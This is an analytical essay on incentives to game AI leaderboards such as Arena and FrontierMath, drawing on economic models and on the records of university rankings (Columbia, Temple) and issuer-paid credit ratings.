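*Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) takes a more favourable view of strong incentives. It models a contest in which people divide their time between creative effort, which is more productive for abler people, and mechanistic effort, such as trying many settings by brute force, which works equally well for everyone. Competition leads the weaker contestants to do too much mechanistic work. Giving more of the reward to the top performers increases creative effort across the whole field. But if AI tools make mechanistic work productive enough, it displaces creative effort and performance no longer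 indicates ability.

They used a language model to count creative and mechanistic techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. All the competitions took place before ChatGPT's release. More capable contestants put in roughly 50% more creative effort and scored about 4% higher, but mechanistic effort did not differ significantly between more and less capable contestants. This fits the assumption that anyone can do the mechanistic work, at least among individual programmers.

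That assumption is the main reason their advice differs from Frankel and Kartik's. If everyone games equally well, gaming can't change the order much, and a bigger prize mainly rewards ability. But a bigger prize mainly rewards gaming if labs differ widely in their skill at gaming and little in their ability to improve models. Evidence on individual programmers can't show which case is closer to the truth for AI labs, because labs have training teams and can choose what to enter.

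Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, leave out gaming. In their model, labs divide investment among real capabilities such as mathematics and coding, and each wants to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can for its money. Labs with similar strengths tend to build similar models, while large differences in strengths can lead them to specialize. In one example with two labs, each four times as productive as its rival in its own field, both invest only in that field. Using data from Arena and OpenRouter, Raman and colleagues found that developers improve most in categories where they lag but keep some of their particular advantages, and that the top of the field is becoming more crowded. Because the model assumes that all investment goes into real capabilities, it can't show how much of the catching up on Arena is gaming.

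### When the reward comes with the rank

In the worked model, every extra point brings a reward, but readers often look only at rank, which a single point can change. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models competing labs whose reward depends only on their final rank. Each lab has a fixed capability, which its rivals know but the benchmark's designer doesn't. It can raise its score through training aimed at the benchmark, with diminishing returns and rising costs.

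They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab would gain by changing only its own. If one exists, no lab games the ranking in it, and the ranking follows true capability. The lab in last place gains nothing from gaming unless it passes the lab above, so it makes no effort. The lab above can then keep its place without gaming, so it makes no effort either, and the same argument applies to each lab up the list.

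Such an equilibrium exists only if overtaking the lab above always costs at least as much as the extra reward. Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and overtaking costs 3. The runner-up gains 6 by spending 3, so it overtakes the leader, which then has reason to respond, and the ranking never settles. If second place were worth 8, the runner-up would gain only 2 by overtaking, so both labs would keep their places. The top of the ranking is therefore least stable when first place gets all the attention. Dividing a leaderboard into broad tiers would remove the contest within each tier but concentrate it at the boundaries.

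Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is an endless race rather than a stable but wrong order. Their result covers only labs that don't randomize, and it assumes scores without noise. With noisy scores, an extra point raises a lab's chance of moving up but doesn't guarantee it. The reward per point is then roughly the value of the next place multiplied by the added chance of reaching it, which is a more realistic version of k. This reward is largest where many models have nearly the same score. The crowding that Raman and colleagues found therefore increases the incentive to game the ranking, even if real progress caused the crowding.

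Labs can also compete by entering more models. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) treats near-copies of a model as separate candidates, each with its own chance of a lucky score. In economic models of rating shopping, a bond issuer similarly collects several ratings and publishes the best. A lab may also want to lead other rankings, such as one for models that anyone can download, which gives it a reason to enter models too weak to lead the overall table.

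The designer of a benchmark can't control what first place is worth, but can make it harder to reach by gaming. Chen and colleagues analyse a method called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same training on the benchmark's tasks before scoring it, so a lab that has already trained its model for those tasks gains little from its head start. They tried this on five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, using a test of what pronouns refer to. Without the common training, 18 extra training steps were enough for one of the models to overtake the next. With 3,000 steps of common training for every model, overtaking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

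The larger figure comes from extending fitted curves far beyond the 3,000 steps plotted, so its exact size is unreliable, but the direction is convincing. In the worked model, the method lowers every lab's a. Halving it at k = 1 would raise the share of variance due to quality from 50% to 80%. However, the evaluator has to be able to train the models, which many labs don't allow for their best ones. Chen and colleagues add that the method costs more and may make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts.

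### Signs that a ranking has stopped measuring

To test whether a ranking still reflects quality, researchers can compare it with a measure that labs have no reason to target, such as results on unpublished tasks or customer renewal rates. If the two agree less as more people rely on the ranking, the theory of muddled information has some support. Rising scores can't settle the question, because improvement and gaming both raise them. Proof that every lab games the ranking wouldn't settle it either, since equal gaming leaves the order unchanged.

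A weaker match could also mean that the models have become more alike. At k = 0.5, quality explains 80% of the variance in scores. If the spread in quality halves and nothing else changes, including the amount of gaming, that share falls to 50%. Researchers would therefore have to compare groups of models with a similar spread in quality, or estimate the spread separately. In either case, the ranking has become less useful to a buyer choosing among the leaders.

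Luck inflates the top scores too, and *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that halving this inflation takes about four times as many tasks. A retest can help separate luck from gaming. A lucky model should lose its advantage on fresh questions of the same kind, while a model that its lab has tuned to the format should keep it. Both should lose their advantage on a different test of the same ability.

Giving every model the same practice before testing provides the most direct evidence of whether unequal practice distorted a ranking. If two benchmarks of similar skills rank the same models differently, but agree after equal practice, then differences in practice probably caused the disagreement. If equal practice hardly changes the order, the labs may all have gamed the test, but the ranking still shows which models are better.

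## Evidence from university rankings

The economic models assume a reward for ranking higher, and researchers have measured that reward for universities. U.S. News has ranked American colleges since the 1980s, and every college counts its applications each year, so there is a long record of how applications changed after a college moved up or down. There is also good evidence of what some universities did to raise their rank, including two cases of reporting false data.

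### What one place is worth

Colleges that improve tend both to rise in the ranking and to attract more applicants, so a link between rank and applications does not by itself show that rankings influence applicants. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2013) compared lists that U.S. News printed in order of rank with lists it printed alphabetically. The alphabetical lists still included data on each college and an explanation of the method, so a patient reader could have worked out the order. Moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications when U.S. News printed the ranks, but had no effect when it listed colleges alphabetically.

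Comparing the two layouts separates the effect of a visible rank from the effect of a college's quality. Applicants can learn about quality from teachers, friends and campus visits under either layout. If quality explained the extra applications, colleges with a better unprinted rank should have gained them too. They didn't, which suggests that applicants were responding to the printed number. The design is weaker than a randomized experiment, because U.S. News chose the layouts and the colleges or years may have differed between them. Still, layout seems to have affected even a decision as expensive as where to go to college.

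If AI buyers behave the same way, a leaderboard's publisher could remove much of the reward for a tiny lead by listing tied models alphabetically. Arena does the opposite when it gives each tied model its own rank.

But grouping creates a boundary, and colleges gain from crossing it. In *Getting on the Front Page*, Bowman and Bastedo (2009) studied 56 national universities and 56 liberal arts colleges that appeared in the top group of the U.S. News rankings between 1997 and 2004. For most of that period, the front page listed the top 50 in each category, and the rest appeared on a later page in smaller type. They compared each college with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between colleges, and adjusted for changes in tuition, spending and the make-up of the student body.

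In the year after a college reached the front page, its acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, for example from 33% to just over 29%. The share of new students who had finished in the top tenth of their high school class rose by 2.3 points. Applications rose by 3.9%, but that estimate is only weakly significant. For liberal arts colleges alone, the estimated rise was 9.6% and much more certain. Reaching the front page did not change the proportion of admitted students who enrolled.

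A change of one place mattered most near the top. Among national universities in the top 25, moving up one place increased applications by about 1.5%, an effect of the same order as Luca and Smith's estimate. Among those ranked 26th to 50th, a change of place had no significant effect on any of the five admissions measures. An AI lab in second place may likewise gain much more from moving up one place than a lab in thirtieth.

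Only nine national universities crossed the front-page line in these years, so the results for that group are uncertain. Improvements at a college could also have both moved it onto the front page and attracted more applicants, and the adjustments may not have accounted for this. Comparing colleges just inside the top 50 with those just outside is a better test. Applications drop by an estimated 2% to 6% at the top-50 cutoff, with no sign of a matching drop in quality.

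Rankings can influence funders as well as applicants. NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* describes research in which exposure to the U.S. News rankings raised public colleges' funding. It leaves open whether colleges respond by improving or by gaming the rankings, and notes that looking better on paper may be cheaper.

It is doubtful that applicants learn much from the ranking. Bowman and Bastedo cite a comparison of 14 research universities in which U.S. News rank poorly predicted how often students had experiences that help them learn. They also cite a study of 107 business programmes in which a magazine's rankings strongly predicted a school's prominence, but prominence was only loosely related to perceived quality. This fits the research on agenda-setting, in which coverage mainly changed what people noticed.

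### How law schools adapted to the formula

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators and faculty at American law schools for *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They use "reactivity" to mean that people change their behavior because they are being measured. For example, a law school that knows how U.S. News calculates its rank can reorganize itself to improve that rank. Espeland and Sauder identified two mechanisms of reactivity, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. They returned to the subject in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (2021), a conversation with the management scholar José Ossandón.

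A ranking can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because people's reactions to a rank help make it true. Suppose two law schools are equally good and chance puts one five places higher. Applicants with high test scores then prefer that school, its average score rises, and the higher average counts in its favour in the next ranking. U.S. News also surveys academics and lawyers about schools' reputations, and respondents who know little about a school may rely on its previous rank. Admissions records from 1996 to 2003 support this idea for some law schools, where a change in rank altered the entering class, which then affected the school's later rank.

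Commensuration means turning different qualities into amounts of one thing. One law school may train public defenders for a rural state, while another sends its graduates to corporate firms in New York. A single score makes the two schools comparable, but it hides their different purposes and makes small differences in score easy to see. A dean who is content with the school's mission still has to explain to alumni why the school fell four places.

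Interviewees said schools shifted money toward what the ranking formula counted. Schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which left less for those in financial need. They also printed glossy brochures for the academics at other schools who would fill in the reputation survey. Career office staff spent time tracking down graduates, because a graduate whose job the school couldn't confirm might lower its employment rate.

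Some schools also changed how they admitted students. U.S. News at that time counted only the test scores of full-time first-year students, so these schools steered applicants with lower scores into part-time programmes or admitted them as second-year transfers. They still taught many of the same people and collected their tuition, but their published average scores rose. U.S. News later began counting part-time students as well.

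The schools could do all this without reporting false numbers. They worked out which parts of the formula were easiest to control and put their effort there, much as the lab in the earlier example spent its 100 hours on a benchmark's question format. Some of the effort probably helped students, since a better-staffed career office can help them find jobs. Interviews are good evidence of how and why administrators made these choices, but poor evidence of how much money the schools shifted. Administrators may also have blamed the ranking for unpopular decisions they would have made anyway.

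### Columbia's figures

Columbia University entered the U.S. News ranking of national universities in 18th place in 1988. By the edition published in 2021, it had risen to second, tied with Harvard and MIT. No other leading university had risen so far. To find out why, a Columbia mathematics professor compared what the university had told U.S. News with what it had published elsewhere or reported to the government (Thaddeus, 2022, *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*).

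Thaddeus checked class sizes, for example, using public records. Nearly all of Columbia's competitors publish a Common Data Set, a standard form that includes detailed class-size figures, but Columbia kept its own private. However, its public online directory listed the enrolment of every class, and the Internet Archive had kept the old pages. Thaddeus compiled a spreadsheet of the classes and removed those that the standard rules exclude, such as laboratory sections. He couldn't tell which of 939 graduate-level classes had any undergraduates in them, so he calculated the result once with all of these classes and once with none, which gave him a range that had to contain the true figure.

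| Measure | Columbia's report to U.S. News | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty working full time | 96.5% | 74.1% | None announced |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 | None announced |

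Columbia's figure for full-time faculty depended on how many part-time faculty it reported. It told U.S. News that it had 173 outside its medical school, but it told the government that it had 1,662. Thaddeus also found that Columbia's student-faculty ratio left out graduate students whom the rules include. All of the top ten universities appeared to do the same. As with equally skilled labs, this would hardly have changed the order among those ten, but it put universities that followed the rules at a disadvantage.

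Thaddeus also questioned reporting that may have been within the rules. Columbia reported spending $3.1 billion a year on instruction, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. A comparison with the university's financial statements indicated that this figure included a large part of the $1.2 billion that its medical centre spent on patient care. The classification mattered because U.S. News gave each dollar Columbia spent on research about a third of the weight of a dollar spent on instruction. Thaddeus acknowledged that the figures reported to U.S. News and the financial statements follow different accounting standards.

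An accurate figure can give a misleading comparison if the ranking formula leaves out the students a university serves least well. Columbia's graduation rate was accurate, but the U.S. News method excluded transfer students, who made up over 30% of Columbia's incoming undergraduates. Among the remaining students, 96% graduated within six years, which put Columbia sixth on that measure. Including transfer students would have lowered the rate to 92% and Columbia's rank to 26th.

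Columbia announced in June 2022 that it would send U.S. News no data that year. In September, it conceded in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that its class-size and faculty-degree figures had rested on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies". It gave the corrected figures shown in the table, but did not concede that the other disputed numbers were wrong. The 57% class-size figure is from autumn 2021, a year after the last term covered by the original 82.5%, and class sizes were growing, so error explains only part of the gap.

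Days later, U.S. News ranked Columbia 18th. The 16-place fall is a poor measure of how much the wrong figures had helped Columbia, because U.S. News had to rank the university without its usual submission. The four measures in the table together made up about 13% of the formula, which is enough to matter when scores are close but doesn't show that they alone lifted Columbia to second. Columbia left the undergraduate ranking in 2023.

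Former students sued, arguing that the false data had drawn them to Columbia and allowed it to overcharge them. TaxProf Blog's *Columbia Settles Class Action Lawsuit Over Its Submission of Incorrect Data* (2025) reproduces a *New York Times* report of a proposed $9 million settlement, in which Columbia did not formally admit wrongdoing. The settlement covered some 22,000 people who were undergraduates between 2016 and 2022, and each would receive about $273 if all of them applied. The total is less than 0.2% of what Columbia spent in the 2020 financial year. Columbia may have lost far more through the damage to its reputation, but the payment alone would be a weak deterrent.

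### Fraud at Temple

Columbia described its errors as methodological, but a jury found deliberate fraud at Temple University's Fox School of Business in Philadelphia. Moshe Porat, dean from 1996 to 2018, worked with two subordinates to send false data to U.S. News. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Former Temple business school dean convicted of admissions fraud* (2021), the false figures included students' grades and average debt, and the number who had taken graduate admissions exams. FOX 29's *Former Temple business dean sentenced in rankings scandal* adds test scores and work experience.

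Prosecutors said the scheme took the school's online MBA to first place for four years in a row. Its part-time MBA ranked as high as seventh in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Moshe Porat*. Porat advertised these positions to applicants, students and donors. FOX 29 reports that the higher rankings helped bring in more students and greatly increased the school's revenue. This is consistent with Luca and Smith's result, but evidence from one school can't show how many of those students would have enrolled anyway.

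In November 2021 the jury convicted Porat of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Prosecutors argued that he had deceived people into paying tuition and making donations by presenting the school's programmes as top-ranked. *Moshe Porat, Former Temple Fox Dean, Sentenced To 14 Months In Prison* (Bleizeffer, 2022) describes the case as the first scandal over business school rankings to reach a criminal court. The judge sentenced Porat to 14 months in prison and fined him $250,000. The two subordinates, a finance manager and a statistics professor, received probation.

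Porat was punished personally, whereas Columbia paid its settlement from university funds. In the economic model, the risk of prison makes a person less willing to game rankings, but only when a court would recognize the method as fraud. Moving weaker applicants to a part-time programme did not carry that risk.

### The boycott and the new formulas

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had long ranked first, announced that it would stop giving data to U.S. News. Harvard's law school did the same that day, and by early 2023 more than 40 law schools had joined them, including most of the highest-ranked. The schools complained that the formula encouraged them to award scholarships for high test scores instead of financial need, and that it gave too little credit for graduates whose schools paid them to do public-interest work. Espeland and Sauder had heard similar complaints in interviews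 15 years earlier.

U.S. News ranked the boycotting schools anyway, which it could do because the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, already publishes much of the necessary data. But the boycott did change the formula. The 2023 law ranking gave less weight to reputation surveys and to entering students' test scores and grades, and it no longer counted spending per student. More than half of the score now depended on whether graduates passed the bar exam and found jobs. That autumn, U.S. News also dropped class size and faculty degrees, the two measures that Columbia had admitted getting wrong, from its undergraduate formula.

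Relying on published data makes it harder for schools to lie, but a new formula also gives them new targets. Thaddeus noted that elite universities had driven down their acceptance rates when U.S. News rewarded selectivity. He predicted that the weight on graduation rates would lead them to pass students whose work did not merit a degree. Bar exam results should be harder to inflate than graduation rates, because law schools don't mark the exam.

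Universities can game world rankings even when the rankings don't use self-reported data. The Shanghai Ranking, one of the best known, bases a fifth of a university's score on how many highly cited researchers name it as their main affiliation. A university can raise that number by paying scientists who work elsewhere to change the affiliation they list. In 2023 the Spanish newspaper *El País* reported that Saudi universities were doing this. The citations may all be real, but little of the research took place at the university that gets the credit.

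In *Gaming the Metrics* (2025), Lokman Meho of the American University of Beirut looked for similar signs in the publication records of universities whose output had grown unusually fast. He found that their researchers had become less likely to be the first or corresponding author, who usually led the work. He also proposes a risk index based on retracted papers and papers in journals that the major databases have dropped. These patterns justify checking a university but don't prove misconduct, since a young university that joins large international projects could also publish many papers it did not lead.

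### Self-reported data and models that anyone can test

Colleges report their own figures once a year, and outsiders often have no way to repeat the count. Columbia gave the government the same student-faculty ratio every year from 2008, and Thaddeus could challenge its class sizes only because old course listings had survived. By contrast, anyone with access to an AI model can rerun a public benchmark on it within days. An invented score like Temple's exam figures would probably be exposed quickly if the model were on general sale, but it could go undetected if outsiders couldn't use the model.

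Retesting helps much less against gaming when the reported numbers are accurate. A law school that moved weaker students out of the count would have passed an audit of its test scores, and a university that bought affiliations would also have passed an audit of its numbers. The closest equivalent in AI is selective disclosure, because retesting the published version of a model wouldn't reveal how many other versions the lab had tried.

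The reward for a high rank may also differ. Students usually choose a college once and can't try all four years beforehand, so they have to rely on rankings in place of experience. AI models are easier to try and replace, so buyers have less reason to rely on rank, and the figure of 1% more applications per place should not carry over to sales of AI models. Labs also have many more chances to gain from a high rank, because a leaderboard can change every week, while U.S. News publishes its college ranking once a year.

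## Evidence from credit ratings, and who pays AI evaluators

A college pays nothing for its place in the U.S. News ranking, but a company that sells bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the seller (issuer) of the bond buys the rating and investors read it for free. Some AI evaluators now earn money from the labs whose models they rank. Credit ratings have a much longer record than AI rankings, and economists have studied how such payments affect ratings.

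A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, to D, for a borrower in default, and grades of BBB or better count as investment grade. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. The agencies originally charged investors, but switched to charging borrowers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying let readers pass ratings on without paying. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that in 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bond issues, with a minimum of $67,500, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

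### How honest ratings become an inflated one

Having issuers pay for their own ratings can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that can ask an agency for a "shadow rating", which stays private unless the issuer pays to publish it. The issuer can then try a second agency and publish only the better result, a practice called ratings shopping.

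Suppose a security deserves a score of 70, and each of two agencies is equally likely, independently, to score it 5 points too high or 5 too low. Each agency is right on average. If the issuer publishes only the higher score, the public sees 65 when both agencies score it too low, which happens one time in four, and 75 otherwise. The published score averages 72.5. With a third agency, all three score it too low only one time in eight, and the average rises to 73.75. If the errors double to 10 points, the average with two agencies is 75. A lab gains in the same way when it tests several variants of a model on Arena and releases the best.

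Publishing both ratings also benefits the issuer, because investors pay more for a security when they are surer of its value. Agencies nearly agree on simple bonds, so an issuer gains little by hiding one rating. They disagree more about complex securities, which makes shopping for ratings more profitable. Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that this is why the issuer-pays model caused little alarm for thirty years and then went wrong. Sales of one complex product, the collateralized debt obligation (CDO), grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006. An issuer who plans to shop may prefer a more complex security because it gives them a wider range of ratings to choose from.

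In the model, investors don't allow for the selection. An investor who knew that the issuer had seen two ratings could subtract 2.5 points, or treat the missing rating as bad news. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors had learned to trust ratings from simple bonds, and would have needed years of results from the new securities to notice the change.

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) model a market in which agencies may understate risk to win business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In an earlier version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues found that agencies inflate ratings more when there are more of these trusting investors, or when they expect inflation to do less damage to their reputations. Competition between agencies can make the problem worse because issuers can take their business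 elsewhere.

### Ratings before and after S&P charged issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to test the effect of payment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched, Moody's gave higher ratings. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. A stronger economy or safer bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings, so neither explains why S&P caught up.

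Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This increase lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

The comparison can't show which agency was more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. But in the published version, Jiang and colleagues report that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring it higher fees or bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Issuers who pay an agency may also share private information with it, which could justify some higher ratings, but a conflict of interest better explains why only these bonds gained.

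### Whether reputation keeps raters honest

Defenders of the issuer-pays model answer that an agency's business depends on its reputation, because issuers would have no reason to buy ratings that investors didn't believe. Becker and Milbourn cite Covitz and Harrison's study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest.

However, a reputation is worth protecting only if it brings future profits, and competition reduces those profits. Becker and Milbourn tested this idea using the growth of Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. Becker and Milbourn examined how ratings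 from Moody's and S&P changed as Fitch's share grew, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in a given year.

Where Fitch grew more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one estimate, companies below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

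Competition is the most plausible cause, because the evidence weighs against two other explanations. Fitch didn't enter industries at random, and it might have grown fastest where default was hard to predict, but accounting figures predicted default just as well in the industries where it grew fastest. Rating shopping is also unlikely, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every US corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't hide a bad grade.

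Covitz and Harrison's data come mostly from years when Fitch was still small, so both findings could be right. Becker and Milbourn also cite evidence that competition improved the work of stock analysts, and that S&P's entry improved the ratings of insurance companies. Stock analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, and they make short-term predictions that events soon confirm or refute. A bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature, so a rating can be wrong for years before anyone can be sure.

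### Adjustments to CDO ratings

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The AAA tranche is paid first, which makes it the safest. The larger this tranche, the more of the CDO the issuer can sell at the highest price. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 CDOs rated by one of the top agencies. It compared the share of each CDO that qualified for AAA under the agency's own model with the share the agency rated AAA.

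In a 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang found that the agency added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share, and that 84% of its adjustments were upward. For the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA shares under the model, the agency raised the average share from 42.6% to 69.4%. It added essentially nothing for the fifth with the largest shares, around 85%.

An adjustment can be justified if analysts know something the model leaves out, but neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor protections such as insurance explained these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The agency had also relaxed its standard for default risk. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both the adjustments and the relaxed standard, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA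 tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, near the bottom of investment grade.

This is strong evidence of inflation, but it doesn't show that fees caused it. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* offers some evidence on the cause. It found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers were only shopping for the best rating, the opposite should be true, because the issuer of a tranche with one rating may have withheld a worse one. The agencies also made upward adjustments when their competitor used more lenient assumptions, which suggests they were lowering their standards to keep business.

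The agency inflated these ratings mainly by adjusting its model's results. Arena's text ranking comes from votes and a published formula, which leaves less room for such adjustments than a scorecard based on expert judgement.

### What changed after the financial crisis

In 2015 S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. It did not admit breaking the law but acknowledged that its relationships with issuers had influenced decisions about updating its CDO model. In 2017 Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million, about 38% of its 2007 revenue, in a similar settlement.

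The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. It also created an office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect the rating agencies every year, and required more disclosure of how well past ratings had performed. SEC rules separated rating work from sales and gave rival agencies access to the information they needed to rate a complex security without being hired, which made it harder to hide a poor rating. Congress also asked the SEC to study having an independent body choose the rating agency for each complex security, but the SEC never adopted such a system, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

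Charging investors for ratings instead has its own problems. Each investor can wait for others to buy the rating and learn from the price, and Skreta and Veldkamp show that the market for ratings could collapse. Investors may also want inflated ratings, because regulations limit some of them to highly rated bonds. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields.

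The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends issuer-pays as the stronger and less biased signal. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often in the decade around the crisis. But ranking securities correctly by risk was of little use to a pension fund whose AAA securities were as risky as BBB ones, because the fund needed to know the actual level of risk. People who read AI rankings mostly want to know the order, so the greater danger for them is inflation that favours paying customers.

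### Who pays Arena

Arena became a company in April 2025, and in September it launched AI Evaluations, a service that sells labs and other businesses detailed analysis of how Arena's users judge models. The Information has named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers, and all four build models that Arena ranks.

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
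| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | Paid service not yet launched |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

The valuation for the first round is from *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026), and the figures for the latest are from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualized revenue projects a recent period's sales over a full year. The Next Web reported in June that Arena's customers pay for what they use, so the income doesn't automatically recur. A large lab could cut its spending quickly if it was unhappy with Arena. How much pressure this puts on Arena depends on how much of the revenue comes from each lab, which Arena does not appear to have published.

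LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026) says that labs want feedback on how to improve their models. According to The Next Web, Arena competes for their money with companies such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human judgements for refining models. In the economic model, buying this information could make a lab better at real improvement, at gaming, or both. Customers might therefore rise in the ranking even if Arena doesn't favour them. CDOs had a similar problem. Griffin and Tang note that their designers had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could often predict a design's rating.

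Arena's investors may also have a stake in the ranking. Lightspeed, which co-led the October round with Khosla Ventures, had led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz, another of Arena's investors, has backed OpenAI and xAI. Research on Moody's gives some reason for concern. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied Moody's two large, stable shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, which together owned about 23.5% of the company. They found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from important companies in which these shareholders had invested. The difference was greater for larger and longer-held investments.

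Arena's investors have backed rival labs, so their interests in which model wins partly offset each other. But they all benefit from Arena's growth, which depends partly on selling to labs. Moody's employees told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the company's culture had shifted towards revenue and market share after its shares began trading in 2000.

### Artificial Analysis and FrontierMath

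Artificial Analysis, which publishes the Intelligence Index, sells subscriptions to businesses that want advice on choosing AI systems. It also runs private tests for AI companies. Its founders say that nobody pays to appear on the public site. They also say they buy access to models through accounts that a lab can't link to them, so that the lab can't give them a better version than ordinary customers get. This protects against deception by a lab, but it would not stop Artificial Analysis from favouring a client. The company does not appear to publish its revenue or the share that comes from labs.

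The best-known funding dispute concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, whereas no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch disclosed at the same time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the original 300 problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

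Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted it should have been more open with the contributors. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. This score doesn't prove that OpenAI had used the solutions, because the released model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have tested the earlier model with more computing time and on a different selection of problems.

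Epoch's main safeguard was to withhold the solutions to some problems from OpenAI, which also made it possible to test for an unfair advantage. If a model had learned from the other solutions, it should have done worse on the withheld problems. In early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems in the hardest tier, and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. This is evidence against cheating, though from a small sample and only one model. The secrecy about the funding was a problem whether or not OpenAI misused its access, because readers in December 2024 had to judge a surprising score without having had time to consider who had paid for the test.

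### Arena's safeguards

When LMArena raised its first $100 million, it promised to stay neutral, test every model under the same published policies, and never put commercial success ahead of users' trust or good science. It publishes its evaluation methods, its rules for pairing models, and some of its data. In October 2026, Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to test AI, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

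Outsiders can use published methods to check the calculation, but they need the votes to check the result. In January 2026, LMArena counted 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 published comparisons, a number equal to about 0.3% of those votes. Publishing every conversation would raise privacy problems and give labs more material for tuning their models. Giving an independent auditor access to all the votes could avoid both problems, and the auditor could also check whether Arena treats customers and non-customers alike.

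### How far the comparison with credit ratings holds

The most important difference is that a bond issuer pays for the public grade itself, whereas Arena's customers pay for private analysis and Arena also ranks models from companies that buy nothing. This makes a direct trade of money for rank less likely, but the separation may not be enough to prevent favouritism. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* found that rating agencies in India gave companies that bought their other services higher ratings than other agencies gave them. Those companies also defaulted more often than others with the same rating. However, the Indian agencies set ratings by judgement, while Arena would have to change its votes, its formula or the way it selects models to favour a customer.

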